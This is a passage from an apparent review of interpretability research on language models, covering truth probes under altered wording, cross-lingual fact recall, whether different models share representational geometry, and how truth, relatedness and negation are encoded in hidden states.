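The researchers tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion weights from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They used four datasets. True-False consists of simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA) are question sets, which they turned into pairs of a question and a right or wrong answer. They then altered the texts by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, putting them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or machine-translating them into French and Spanish.

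Earlier studies trained a probe on ordinary statements and tested it on altered ones. When such a probe fails, the hidden states may still separate true from false, but along a different direction than the one the probe learned. Haller and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each altered version. The probe for French statements, for example, was trained on French statements, so if it still did badly, a change in direction alone could not explain the failure.

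To measure how unfamiliar a text was to the model, they used perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where u₁ to u_N are the tokens of the text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose between ten equally likely ones.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.98 on the unaltered datasets, and at least 0.96 on True-False. AUROC fell on all four datasets as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of AUROC against perplexity for several models, where a more negative number means a faster decline. The last column is for a method without a probe, in which the model judges whether the statement is correct.

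| Model | Probe, True-False | Probe, MMLU | Model's own judgment, True-False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 | −0.64 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 | −0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 | −0.37 |

(The probes are small nonlinear networks. The paper calls the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so they are mainly useful for comparing models.)

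The largest model had the steepest decline and the smaller of the two Gemma models had almost none, so small model size doesn't explain the effect. But the 70B model's own judgments held up much better than its probe did, so the model must have kept information about truth that the probe at the end of the statement missed. One possible reason is that larger models' hidden states have more dimensions, which makes it harder to train a probe on the same number of statements. Another is that the researchers chose the best layer using the unaltered statements and kept it for every altered version. If a model needs a few more layers to process a misspelt or translated statement, a probe at the original layer reads it too early, and retraining the probe at that layer doesn't correct this.

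Perplexity seems to be a reasonable, though indirect, measure. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could count how often each statement's six-token sequences occur in it. Statements with rarer sequences had higher perplexity (a correlation of −0.69), and separability also declined as the sequences became rarer.

Translation doesn't fit this pattern, because it noticeably reduced the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B without measurably raising perplexity. Unfamiliar wording therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model may represent the truth of French and Spanish statements less clearly than that of English ones, or the machine translations may contain errors. The first explanation would count against the second claim, because how clearly the model represents the truth of the same content would depend on the language. Negation left the probes' AUROC unchanged, which fits the evidence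 that models represent negation well.

### Misreading and missing knowledge

Some of the alterations might have made the statements hard to read. Stray punctuation every five characters breaks up most words, and a few typos can garble the one name that determines whether a statement is true. A probe would then fail because the model didn't recognise the statement, even if the model represents the fact well.

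Haller and colleagues tested whether the decline came from facts the model had never learned. They restricted the MMLU test to questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, and separability declined about as fast as before. This rules out missing knowledge as the main cause. But because the model answered the questions in their unaltered form, the control doesn't show that it could read the altered versions.

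Paraphrases are a more natural test because they should be just as readable as the original. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two models with 7 billion weights each on about 600 multiple-choice science questions, first as originally worded and then as paraphrased by the other model. The answer options stayed the same. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the paraphrases. Qwen2.5, for example, fell from 90% to 84% on the easier set.

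The six-point drop is modest, equal to 18 of 300 questions. Some of it may be an artefact, because Navarro Carranza checked paraphrases by hand and found that some had added or lost information. A few questions also went from wrong to right. The study measured answers, not hidden states, so it doesn't establish whether the knowledge itself depended on the wording. But these models answered most questions correctly in both versions, which would be surprising if their knowledge were tied to exact phrasing.

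### Facts available in only one language

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, tested more directly whether a model that learned a fact in one language can use it in another. They collected Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, wrote 384 questions about them, and translated each question into the other 11 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, and the answer is Tobias Meister, who had an article only in the German Wikipedia. A model with one store of facts for all languages should be able to answer in Japanese if it can answer in German.

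The main score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both the original language and the other one. The transfer score is the same share among only the questions that the model got right in the original language, so it isn't affected by facts the model never learned. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best main score, 41.6%, with a transfer score of 65.0%. Dividing the main score by the transfer score gives the share of questions it answered correctly in the original language, about 64%. GPT-4o had the best transfer score, 67.0%. Four smaller open models had transfer scores between 17% and 40%.

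All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may have a smaller gap. Size alone didn't close the gap in the Qwen 2.5 series, where larger models got more facts right but the transfer score rose by only about 7 points between the version with 14 billion weights and one five times as large.

Facts transferred much better between languages with the same script. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian but 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Indonesian isn't related to the European languages in the test, but it also uses the Latin alphabet. This suggests the spelling of names matters, because "Tobias Meister" is made of the same tokens in German and Indonesian but not in Japanese.

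Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

| Help in the prompt | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3% |
| A hint to use knowledge from another language | 64.4% |
| The name of that language | 70.0% |
| The article's title in that language | 75.8% |
| The relevant text in that language | 96.0% |

The last row is the control that the probe experiments lack. Given the text, the model could interpret the question, find the answer in another language and state it correctly almost every time. Its failures without help were therefore mostly failures to retrieve the fact from its weights. The middle rows show that it could retrieve some of those facts when the prompt named the language or the article.

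The benchmark relies on the assumption that if a language has no Wikipedia article on a topic, the training data in that language contains little about it. This is only roughly true, and where it is false, transfer would look better than it is. For example, if a Japanese website also mentioned Tobias Meister, a model could answer in Japanese without transferring anything from German.

### Shared concepts without shared facts

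The patching and ECLeKTic results are compatible because they involve different tasks. To translate "molino" as "moulin", a model needs a concept of a mill that works in several languages. To name, in Japanese, the actor who dubs Brad Pitt in German, it also needs to connect the two actors, and it may have learned that connection only from German text.

The lookup account of factual memory shows how a model could have the concepts in common but not the facts. In that account, an MLP retrieves a fact when the hidden state's match with a key (their product) is high enough. Suppose that the hidden state for Brad Pitt is again a sum z_C + z_ℓ, and that all these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. If the model learned a fact only from German text, its key may have become z_C + z_German. The match is then

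- 2 for a German question, because both parts match;
- 1 for a Japanese question, because only the concept matches.

If the MLP needs a match of at least 1.5, it retrieves the fact in German but not in Japanese, although the concept part of the vector is the same in both. The key 2z_C would have given a match of 2 in both languages, but nothing in the German training text would have made the model more likely to learn it. This is similar to the reversal curse, in which the order in which a sentence states a fact limits how a model can retrieve it. It would also explain why naming the original language helps, if that adds some of z_German to the hidden state. No one has shown that the models in ECLeKTic work like this, but the example proves that even a perfect separation of content and form in the hidden states wouldn't guarantee that a fact learned in one language could be retrieved in another.

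The problem is worse for names, because most are much rarer than "mill" or "skirt", and Körner and colleagues found that rare words connect less reliably to the shared space. The model may not even recognise a familiar name in a different script. The Transformer Circuits Thread account of Claude 3.5 Haiku describes features for unfamiliar names that are active by default and lead to a response saying that the model can't answer. Features for familiar people suppress these default features. If a Japanese spelling doesn't activate the features for a familiar person, the model would be unable to answer, even if its weights contain the fact.

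The gap probably doesn't extend to all facts. Dumas and colleagues cite Fierro and colleagues (2025), who found that multilingual models recall facts largely through mechanisms that don't depend on the language. Facts such as the capital of France appear in the training data of every major language, so a model has many chances to learn a key that works for all of them. But it could also have learned the fact separately in each language, so correct answers about Paris in ten languages are weak evidence of a shared store.

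For the second claim, this means that the meaning of common words and of negation is largely shared across languages, but whether the model can recall facts about less common things often depends on the language it learned them in. Someone who mapped the model's knowledge using only Japanese prompts might find the right concepts for Brad Pitt, dubbing and German films, and still record the name of his German voice actor as unknown.

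## Whether different models share one geometry, and where it comes from

Translation experiments compare languages inside one model, so they can't show whether other models share its geometry. An arrangement of countries and capitals found in only one model would just be that model's way of encoding them, but if many separately trained models learned the same arrangement, something they had in common must have produced it. The subject matter is one candidate.

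Two models can share a geometry to different degrees. Suppose three models each place four cities on a line:

| City | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Lyon | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Rome | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Milan | 6 | −2 | 12 |

The three geometries are similar, because each city's nearest neighbour is always the other city in its country. A and B can also be aligned by a linear map plus a constant, since a city at position x in A is at 10 − 2x in B. No such formula maps A to C. Only identical geometries can be read interchangeably without conversion, and no two of these are identical. A program built to read A's positions would misread B's without the formula.

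Training doesn't push separate models toward identical coordinates, because different coordinates can produce the same predictions, as in the earlier example with male⇒female and English⇒French. It is therefore more realistic to hope that different models' geometries can be aligned.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different data or different media. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event. Huh and colleagues reason that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so capable models should end up with similar ones. They also expect larger models to be better at finding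 the best representation, and to prefer simple ones.

A vision model and a language model take different inputs and usually have different numbers of dimensions, so nobody can compare their vectors directly. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model, and counted how many of these belonged to the same image–caption pairs. The score is

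(1/n) Σᵢ |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

where n is 1,024, k is 10, and the two N's are the sets of neighbours of item i. A score of 1 means that all the neighbours match, and chance gives about 0.01. They computed the score for every combination of layers and kept the highest.

Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Part of the gap may come from information that captions leave out, since longer captions matched the images better. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the models that could do more tasks were more alike.

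### What the scores measure

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One such score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items and runs from 0 to 1. For n items represented by unrelated d-dimensional vectors, its chance level grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so wider models look more alike. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, and doesn't depend on width. Deeper models also get higher scores on either measure, because they have more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score.

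Their correction is to shuffle which caption goes with which image and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layers. After many shuffles, they take a threshold τ that chance rarely exceeds, and convert the real score s into

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17, and anything below 0.4 becomes 0.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA with the vision models correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability, and afterwards at 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, which is how Models A and C are related in the table of cities.

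In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even the shared neighbours reflect only broad categories. In a set of 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour may be only loosely related to it because the set contains nothing closer. If there are just two cars, both models will pair them. In a much larger set, the car's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it might be a caption that names the same make.

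To test this, they kept the 1,024 original items as queries but searched for their neighbours among 15 million. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour, though both remained far above chance. Pairs of models for the same medium still matched well in larger collections, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the drop. Image and text models still matched only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, for example by always taking the nearest 1%. Ten of 1,024 items is also about 1%, so the agreement that survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues may be equally coarse.

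Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend towards closer matches levels off in more recent language models, and that richer captions don't produce agreement on fine detail. This seriously weakens the case that the shared geometry contains facts, since broad categories don't determine which city is the capital of France.

Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and reports a CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights, but 0.612 between trained ones. A high CKA between two trained models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same thing, unless untrained models with the same design score lower.

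### Translating between models

One way to test directly whether two geometries can be aligned is to fit a map on some items and try it on others. Zada, Nastase and colleagues did this in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* with three versions of BERT, an older type of language model, one trained only on English text, one only on Chinese and one only on French. They matched 1,649 sentences across translations of *The Little Prince* and computed an average vector for each sentence. At each layer, they used half of the sentences to find the rotation that best aligned two models, then measured how well the rotated vectors correlated with the other model's vectors on the remaining half. This is a strict test because a rotation can't change the distances between vectors.

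Relative to untrained copies of the models, the average correlation was 0.115. It rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later intermediate layers, then fell to 0.116 in the last. English and French generally matched each other better than either matched Chinese. Models that have never seen the same language therefore share a small amount of structure that their common design doesn't explain. The test may also have been easy, because the sentences came from a single children's book whose professional translators aimed to preserve its meaning.

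One model can be useful to another even if their geometries match poorly. Huh and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues (2022), who connected a vision model to a language model through a single linear layer and got good answers to questions about images. But that layer had to learn from examples, and the language model's own layers did the rest of the processing. Koepke and colleagues cite research showing that networks can be functionally similar while their representations are misaligned.

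Both methods need paired examples, such as a sentence and its translation. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates between the vector spaces of different models without any pairs. According to Koepke and colleagues, it relies on cycle consistency, which means that a vector translated into the other space and back should end up where it started.

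Cycle consistency alone doesn't determine the right translation. In the table of cities, the correct map from A to B is 10 − 2x. The map 2x − 2 also sends A's four positions to B's four positions, and reversing it recovers every starting position, but it sends Paris to Milan and Lyon to Rome. This is possible because the four cities are arranged symmetrically. Thousands of irregularly placed points should allow far fewer such mistakes, so a successful translation without pairs would be good evidence that the two geometries have a common shape. Koepke and colleagues object that results of this kind come from restricted settings and don't carry over to large, realistic collections of images and text. Even where the method works, it only produces a translator, and someone has to build a new one for each pair of spaces using sample vectors from both.

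### How context moves concepts

The hidden state for a word depends on the text before it, so a concept doesn't have one fixed position even within a model. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how context moves concepts in 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, such as "Thinking of the following concept: owl", and into five other prompts, including one about the sensory and perceptual properties of an owl and one about the feelings it evokes. A word's displacement is the difference between its hidden state in one of these five prompts and its hidden state in the neutral one.

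The strongest direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variation in how a prompt about feelings moved words, so a single vector cannot fully describe the prompt's effect. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning generally moved less.

To test whether two models share these movements, the researchers predicted the displacements of 20% of the words in a target model from those of the other 80%. The prediction for a word w is

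φ̂(w) = Σⱼ sⱼ φ(wⱼ) / Σⱼ |sⱼ|

where φ(wⱼ) is the displacement of another word wⱼ in the target model, and sⱼ is how similar the displacements of w and wⱼ are in the source model. If "owl" moves in nearly the same way as "hawk" in Qwen, for example, the prediction for "owl" in Llama gives a lot of weight to how "hawk" moves in Llama. The source model supplies only the weights, so the two models can have quite different coordinates.

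With Qwen2.5-7B as the source, this partly predicted both how far a word moved and how its direction differed from the average in Llama, Ministral and Gemma. It did clearly better than shuffled weights, which scored near zero. The movements are therefore partly shared across models, as are the positions of the concepts. For the positions, most pairs of models had a CKA above 0.7 at matching depths, using a version of the measure that avoids inflation from small samples.

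Hu and colleagues also compared the movements in each model with those in Qwen2.5-32B. The closeness of the match correlated more strongly with a model's MMLU score (0.78) than with its size (0.31). They caution that more capable models may also have had better training data. The models also aren't all independent, because the three Ministral models were made by pruning a larger Mistral model in the sample and then training the smaller versions to imitate it. The study used only English words.

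### The world or its description

Models may share a geometry because they recover the structure of the world, or because they absorb the same statistics from similar text. These explanations are closer than they seem, since the mathematical argument that Huh and colleagues offer for the first is itself about statistics. They consider a model that learns to tell observations that occur close together from randomly chosen pairs. Under certain conditions, the best possible vectors f(a) and f(b) satisfy

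f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability of the two observations occurring together and c is a constant. The logarithm is their pointwise mutual information (PMI). If two words each occur in 1% of passages and occur together in 0.1%, they co-occur ten times as often as chance would predict, and their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3.

If every event has exactly one image and one description, and no two events share either, then images co-occur exactly as often as the corresponding descriptions, so a vision model and a language model learn the same inner products. But this requires descriptions that leave nothing out. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour. The two explanations predict different geometries only where text is selective or wrong about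 which things go together in the world.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't show what a representation is about. A vector that responds to birds might represent birds or something that regularly appears with them, and two models could match perfectly in either case. The paper suggests a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

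Hu and colleagues argue that the geometry they found reflects more than word co-occurrence. The language models matched one another better than they matched word2vec and GloVe, two older methods that use co-occurrence to give each word one fixed vector. The match between models also weakened when the researchers scrambled the contexts. This is good evidence that the models share more than co-occurrence could provide. However, language models learn from whole passages, so they could also share statistical regularities of text that word co-occurrence doesn't capture.

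### How word counts produce a hierarchy

The statistical explanation is most convincing where someone can derive the geometry from the counts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, by Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart, does this for "is-a" relations, such as the fact that an owl is a bird. The derivation starts from a table M, whose entry for words i and j is

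M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

where P_i is how often word i occurs and P_ij is how often the two words occur together. This is close to their PMI when they co-occur about as often as chance would predict. Earlier research had shown that word2vec's vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern that multiplication by M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

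The main assumption is that M_ij depends only on how far apart two words are in the hierarchy and falls as the distance grows. Take a simplified case with only "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree". Let the entry be 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two animals or two plants, and 0.2 for an animal and a plant. The eigenvectors of this table are:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.9;
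- (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants, with eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1;
- (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), which separate birds from fish and flowers from trees, with eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

To get the words' coordinates, we rescale each eigenvector to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue:

| Word | Common part | Animal or plant | Bird or fish | Flower or tree |
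|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fish | 0.69 | 0.52 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Flower | 0.69 | −0.52 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tree | 0.69 | −0.52 | 0 | −0.50 |

One coordinate now separates animals from plants, even though the method used no labels marking birds and fish as animals. The broad division also has a larger eigenvalue than the finer ones, as it will whenever words in the same branch co-occur more than words in different branches. A model that can represent only the first two coordinates would put "bird" and "fish" at the same point but still separate them from plants. If images have similar statistics, this might help explain why vision and language models agree on broad categories but not on details.

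Nava and Wyart proved the general result for symmetrical hierarchies of any depth in which every category has two subcategories. They tested it on many small hierarchies from WordNet, using both word2vec and the output-side word vectors of Gemma 2B. In both, the leading eigenvectors matched the predictions much better than they did with the words shuffled. Vectors built from the co-occurrence model alone also reproduced the angles of nearly 90 degrees that Park and colleagues found between a category and its refinements, so those angles don't require a special mechanism for hierarchies.

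The circle of months that Karkada and colleagues studied has the same kind of explanation. How often two months co-occur depends only on the interval between them, so the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table are waves. The two waves that complete one cycle per year give month m the coordinates (cos 2πm/12, sin 2πm/12), which places the months on a circle. In related work that Nava and Wyart cite, two-valued attributes such as gender produce the parallel offsets between "man" and "woman" and between "king" and "queen".

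These derivations apply directly to word2vec-style vectors. Nava and Wyart don't explain how training a transformer leads to the same geometry, and they left out words with more than one meaning in their set. The derivations also don't rule out a link between the geometry and the world. Co-occurrence counts explain how the hierarchy gets into the vectors, but "bird" and "fish" presumably occur together because people write about animals together, which they do partly because animals are alike.

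### Evidence that could separate the explanations

One way to separate the two explanations is to use models trained without text. Huh and colleagues built an arrangement of colours from photographs alone, by counting how often colours occur within four pixels of each other. They compared it with arrangements of 20 colour words from two language models, and both kinds roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colours. The language models were trained only on text, so text must contain much information about how colours relate. This supports the view that different media can lead to the same structure, at least for a small, well-ordered set of concepts.

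Koepke and colleagues found a much weaker match in large collections, which suggests that colour is a favourable case. Photographs also aren't a neutral record of the world, because people choose what to photograph, just as they choose what to write about. Models that learn by predicting the results of actions might be a better comparison, since their data needn't come from human descriptions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes this extension of the hypothesis as largely unexplored.

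The other way is to look at cases where text and the world differ. English text probably mentions black sheep out of proportion to their number, because "black sheep" is an idiom, while most sheep in photographs are white. If language models place "sheep" closer to "black" than vision models do, they have learned a habit of speech. If more capable language models place "sheep" closer to "white" than less capable ones do, that supports the explanation that they recover the structure of the world. None of the experiments described here selected such cases, and in ordinary cases the two explanations mostly predict the same result.

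Agreement between language models can't replace such a test, because their training texts overlap and many models could therefore learn the same mistake.

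## Whether the geometry encodes truth or only what goes together

Even a geometry that every model shares might record only which things go together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both connect Paris with the right country, but only the first is true. A hidden state that records the connection but not the negation would look like a record of truth in any experiment that uses only affirmative sentences.

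Four statements can tell the two apart. Let b be +1 if the city and the country belong together and −1 if they don't, and let p be +1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it is negated:

| Statement | b | p | b·p | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | +1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | −1 | −1 | +1 | Yes |

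Truth is the product b·p, and no weighted sum of b and p can separate the true statements from the false ones, even with a constant added. Suppose the score αb + βp + c were positive for both true statements and negative for both false ones. The scores of the two true statements add up to 2c, and so do the scores of the two false ones, so c would have to be both positive and negative.

A linear probe therefore can't read truth from hidden states that contain only b and p. If one linear probe separates all four kinds of statement, the model must have computed the product b·p as a new feature. Two units of an MLP are enough for this, because b·p = |b + p| − 1 and two units can compute an absolute value. By contrast, b could come straight from how often two names occur together in text.

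It helps to write the hidden state of such a statement as

h = m + b·u + p·v + (b·p)·w

where m is an average and u, v and w are the directions for relatedness, polarity (affirmative or negated) and truth. Suppose someone trains a probe with direction d on affirmative statements only. Truth and relatedness coincide there, so the probe can use either. On negated statements, the gap between its scores for true and false ones is proportional to d·w − d·u. If the probe relies more on relatedness than on truth, it ranks the negated statements backwards, so an AUROC near 0 is a clear sign of relatedness.

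Training a probe on negated statements alone doesn't help. Truth is then just −b, and the probe can score perfectly without any truth feature. (This also applies to the probes that Haller and colleagues retrained on negated text.)

### One truth direction or two

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trace how the idea of a truth direction developed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions that separated true from false statements across topics and sentence structures, in hidden states that causally influenced the output. However, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that some earlier, nonlinear truth classifiers failed when statements were negated. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler then proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true from false in both affirmative and negated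 sentences. The other does so for affirmative sentences but gives the reverse answer for negated ones.

In the formula above, the general direction is w. Researchers usually call the other direction a polarity direction, which is misleading because it doesn't record whether the sentence contains "not". It records truth multiplied by polarity, which is b·p·p, or b, so it is the relatedness direction u.

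The usual way of calculating the two directions confirms this. Subtracting the average false statement from the average true one gives 2w + 2u for affirmative sentences and 2w − 2u for negated ones. The sum of these is 4w and the difference is 4u, and neither contains the polarity term v.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), an independent study of small models, measured both directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements, so the model represented truth as well as relatedness. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If the truth and relatedness components are perpendicular, this means the relatedness component was about one and a half times as long as the truth component.

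### When truth overtakes relatedness

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the hidden state at the full stop of affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes classified new affirmative statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, the AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but the probes in the middle layers performed well.

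They also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along the two directions that Bürger and colleagues had described. At layer 7, the relatedness direction accounted for about 38% and the general truth direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the truth direction accounted for more than the relatedness direction, whose share was falling. The two-dimensional subspace therefore appears to be a stage in how the model processes a sentence, not the final form in which it represents truth.

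This also explains how an AUROC can go from near 0 to near 1 within a few layers while the features change gradually. Whether the probe ranks the negated statements correctly depends only on the sign of d·w − d·u, which flips when truth outweighs relatedness along the probe's direction.

Asking the model to judge a statement changes the truth direction again. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement and "Answer:" after it, the direction became almost perpendicular to the original. When they kept the question but removed "Answer:", it stayed close to the original. Much of the change therefore seems to come from preparing an answer rather than from reading the statement with a question in mind. Anyone storing a truth direction would have to record the prompt as well as the model and layer.

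### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues then made the statements harder to verify without requiring more obscure facts. The table gives the share of all variation in the hidden states at layer 25 that lay along each task's own truth direction:

| Task | Example | Share along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% |
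| Counting two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| Counting five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1% |
| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | 1.0% |
| Three arithmetic operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | 0.5% |

Probes trained on single facts also worked on statements that joined two facts with "and". Probes trained and tested on counting two cities were nearly perfect. With five cities, even a probe trained on five reached only 0.82, and one trained on two reached 0.57. Most of the decline had already appeared at three cities.

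The algebra suggests why the boundary lies there. "And" can be checked with a sum instead of a product. If b₁ and b₂ are each 1 when the city belongs to the country named with it and 0 otherwise, both claims are true only when b₁ + b₂ = 2, and a linear probe can detect that sum. The statement about Paris and Marseille can be checked in the same way. An "exactly two of three" statement, however, is false if too few or too many cities match. The true case lies between the false ones, so no linear function of the sum can separate it from them. The model has to count the matches and compare the total with the number in the statement.

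Arithmetic gave a similar pattern. Truth directions appeared in later layers than for simple facts, and at layer 25 only equations with one operation separated well. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on those with three. But a probe trained on one-operation equations scored 0.96 on the factual statements without an instruction and 1.0 with an instruction. Simple arithmetic and simple facts therefore largely share a truth direction, although they use different words and involve different kinds of knowledge.

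Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so a poor score might mean that the model couldn't do the task. They argue that this can't explain the poor transfer from two cities to five, because a probe trained on five cities had some success. Statements with more cities were also longer, the largest model had only 9 billion weights, and a nonlinear probe might have found more. The results show a limit of linear truth directions in these models, but they don't establish a limit on what larger models can represent.

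### When the answers ignore the negation

A model could compute b·p and still give an answer that follows b. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the answers of six open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models had to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" as true or false. The study reports a sensitivity score, which the table converts to AUROC. For the answers, it measures how well the model's preference for "True" over "False" ranked the statements:

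| Model | Probe, before post-training | Answers, before | Answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The Gemma models gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False" before post-training, so their scores are less reliable.)

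Apertus ranked the statements mostly backwards, as a model that ignored the negation would. Its AUROC was 0.07 when the statement came before the question. Laubrock concludes that such models represented the truth but had a faulty readout, the computation that turns what a hidden state represents into an answer, and that post-training repaired this readout.

The perfect probe scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because Laubrock trained those probes only on negated statements, where −b is enough to get a perfect score. Training probes on affirmative statements and testing them on negated ones is more informative. Before post-training, these probes scored 0.18 in OLMo 2 and 0.16 in Apertus, which means that they had mainly learned relatedness. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, the scores were 0.69 and 0.98. Fine-tuning therefore made the direction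 that separates true affirmative statements from false ones depend more on truth.

Activation patching shows that the two models changed in different places. Laubrock took hidden states from the fine-tuned version of each model and put them into the version before post-training. In OLMo 2, replacing the states of the statement's own tokens at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. The earlier version still did all the later processing, so its later layers could evidently use the truth of a negated statement once the hidden states represented it in the right form. In Apertus, the same kind of patch produced at most 23% of the improvement, while replacing the states after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, produced 96% at layer 10. "Misread" therefore describes Apertus better than OLMo 2. Nobody has checked statement by statement whether the wrong answers followed relatedness.

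Post-training helped little where the models lacked knowledge. On affirmative statements about more varied facts, the probe for OLMo 2 had an AUROC of 0.94 before post-training, and the model's answers had an AUROC of 0.90. A better readout could therefore improve the answers only slightly, and post-training barely changed them.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in six open models that had to complete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model was right if it gave "mammal" a higher score than "frog", so guessing would be right half the time. The models were right on 92–97% of the affirmative sentences but only 45–58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation shifted the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often not far enough for the right answer to score higher.

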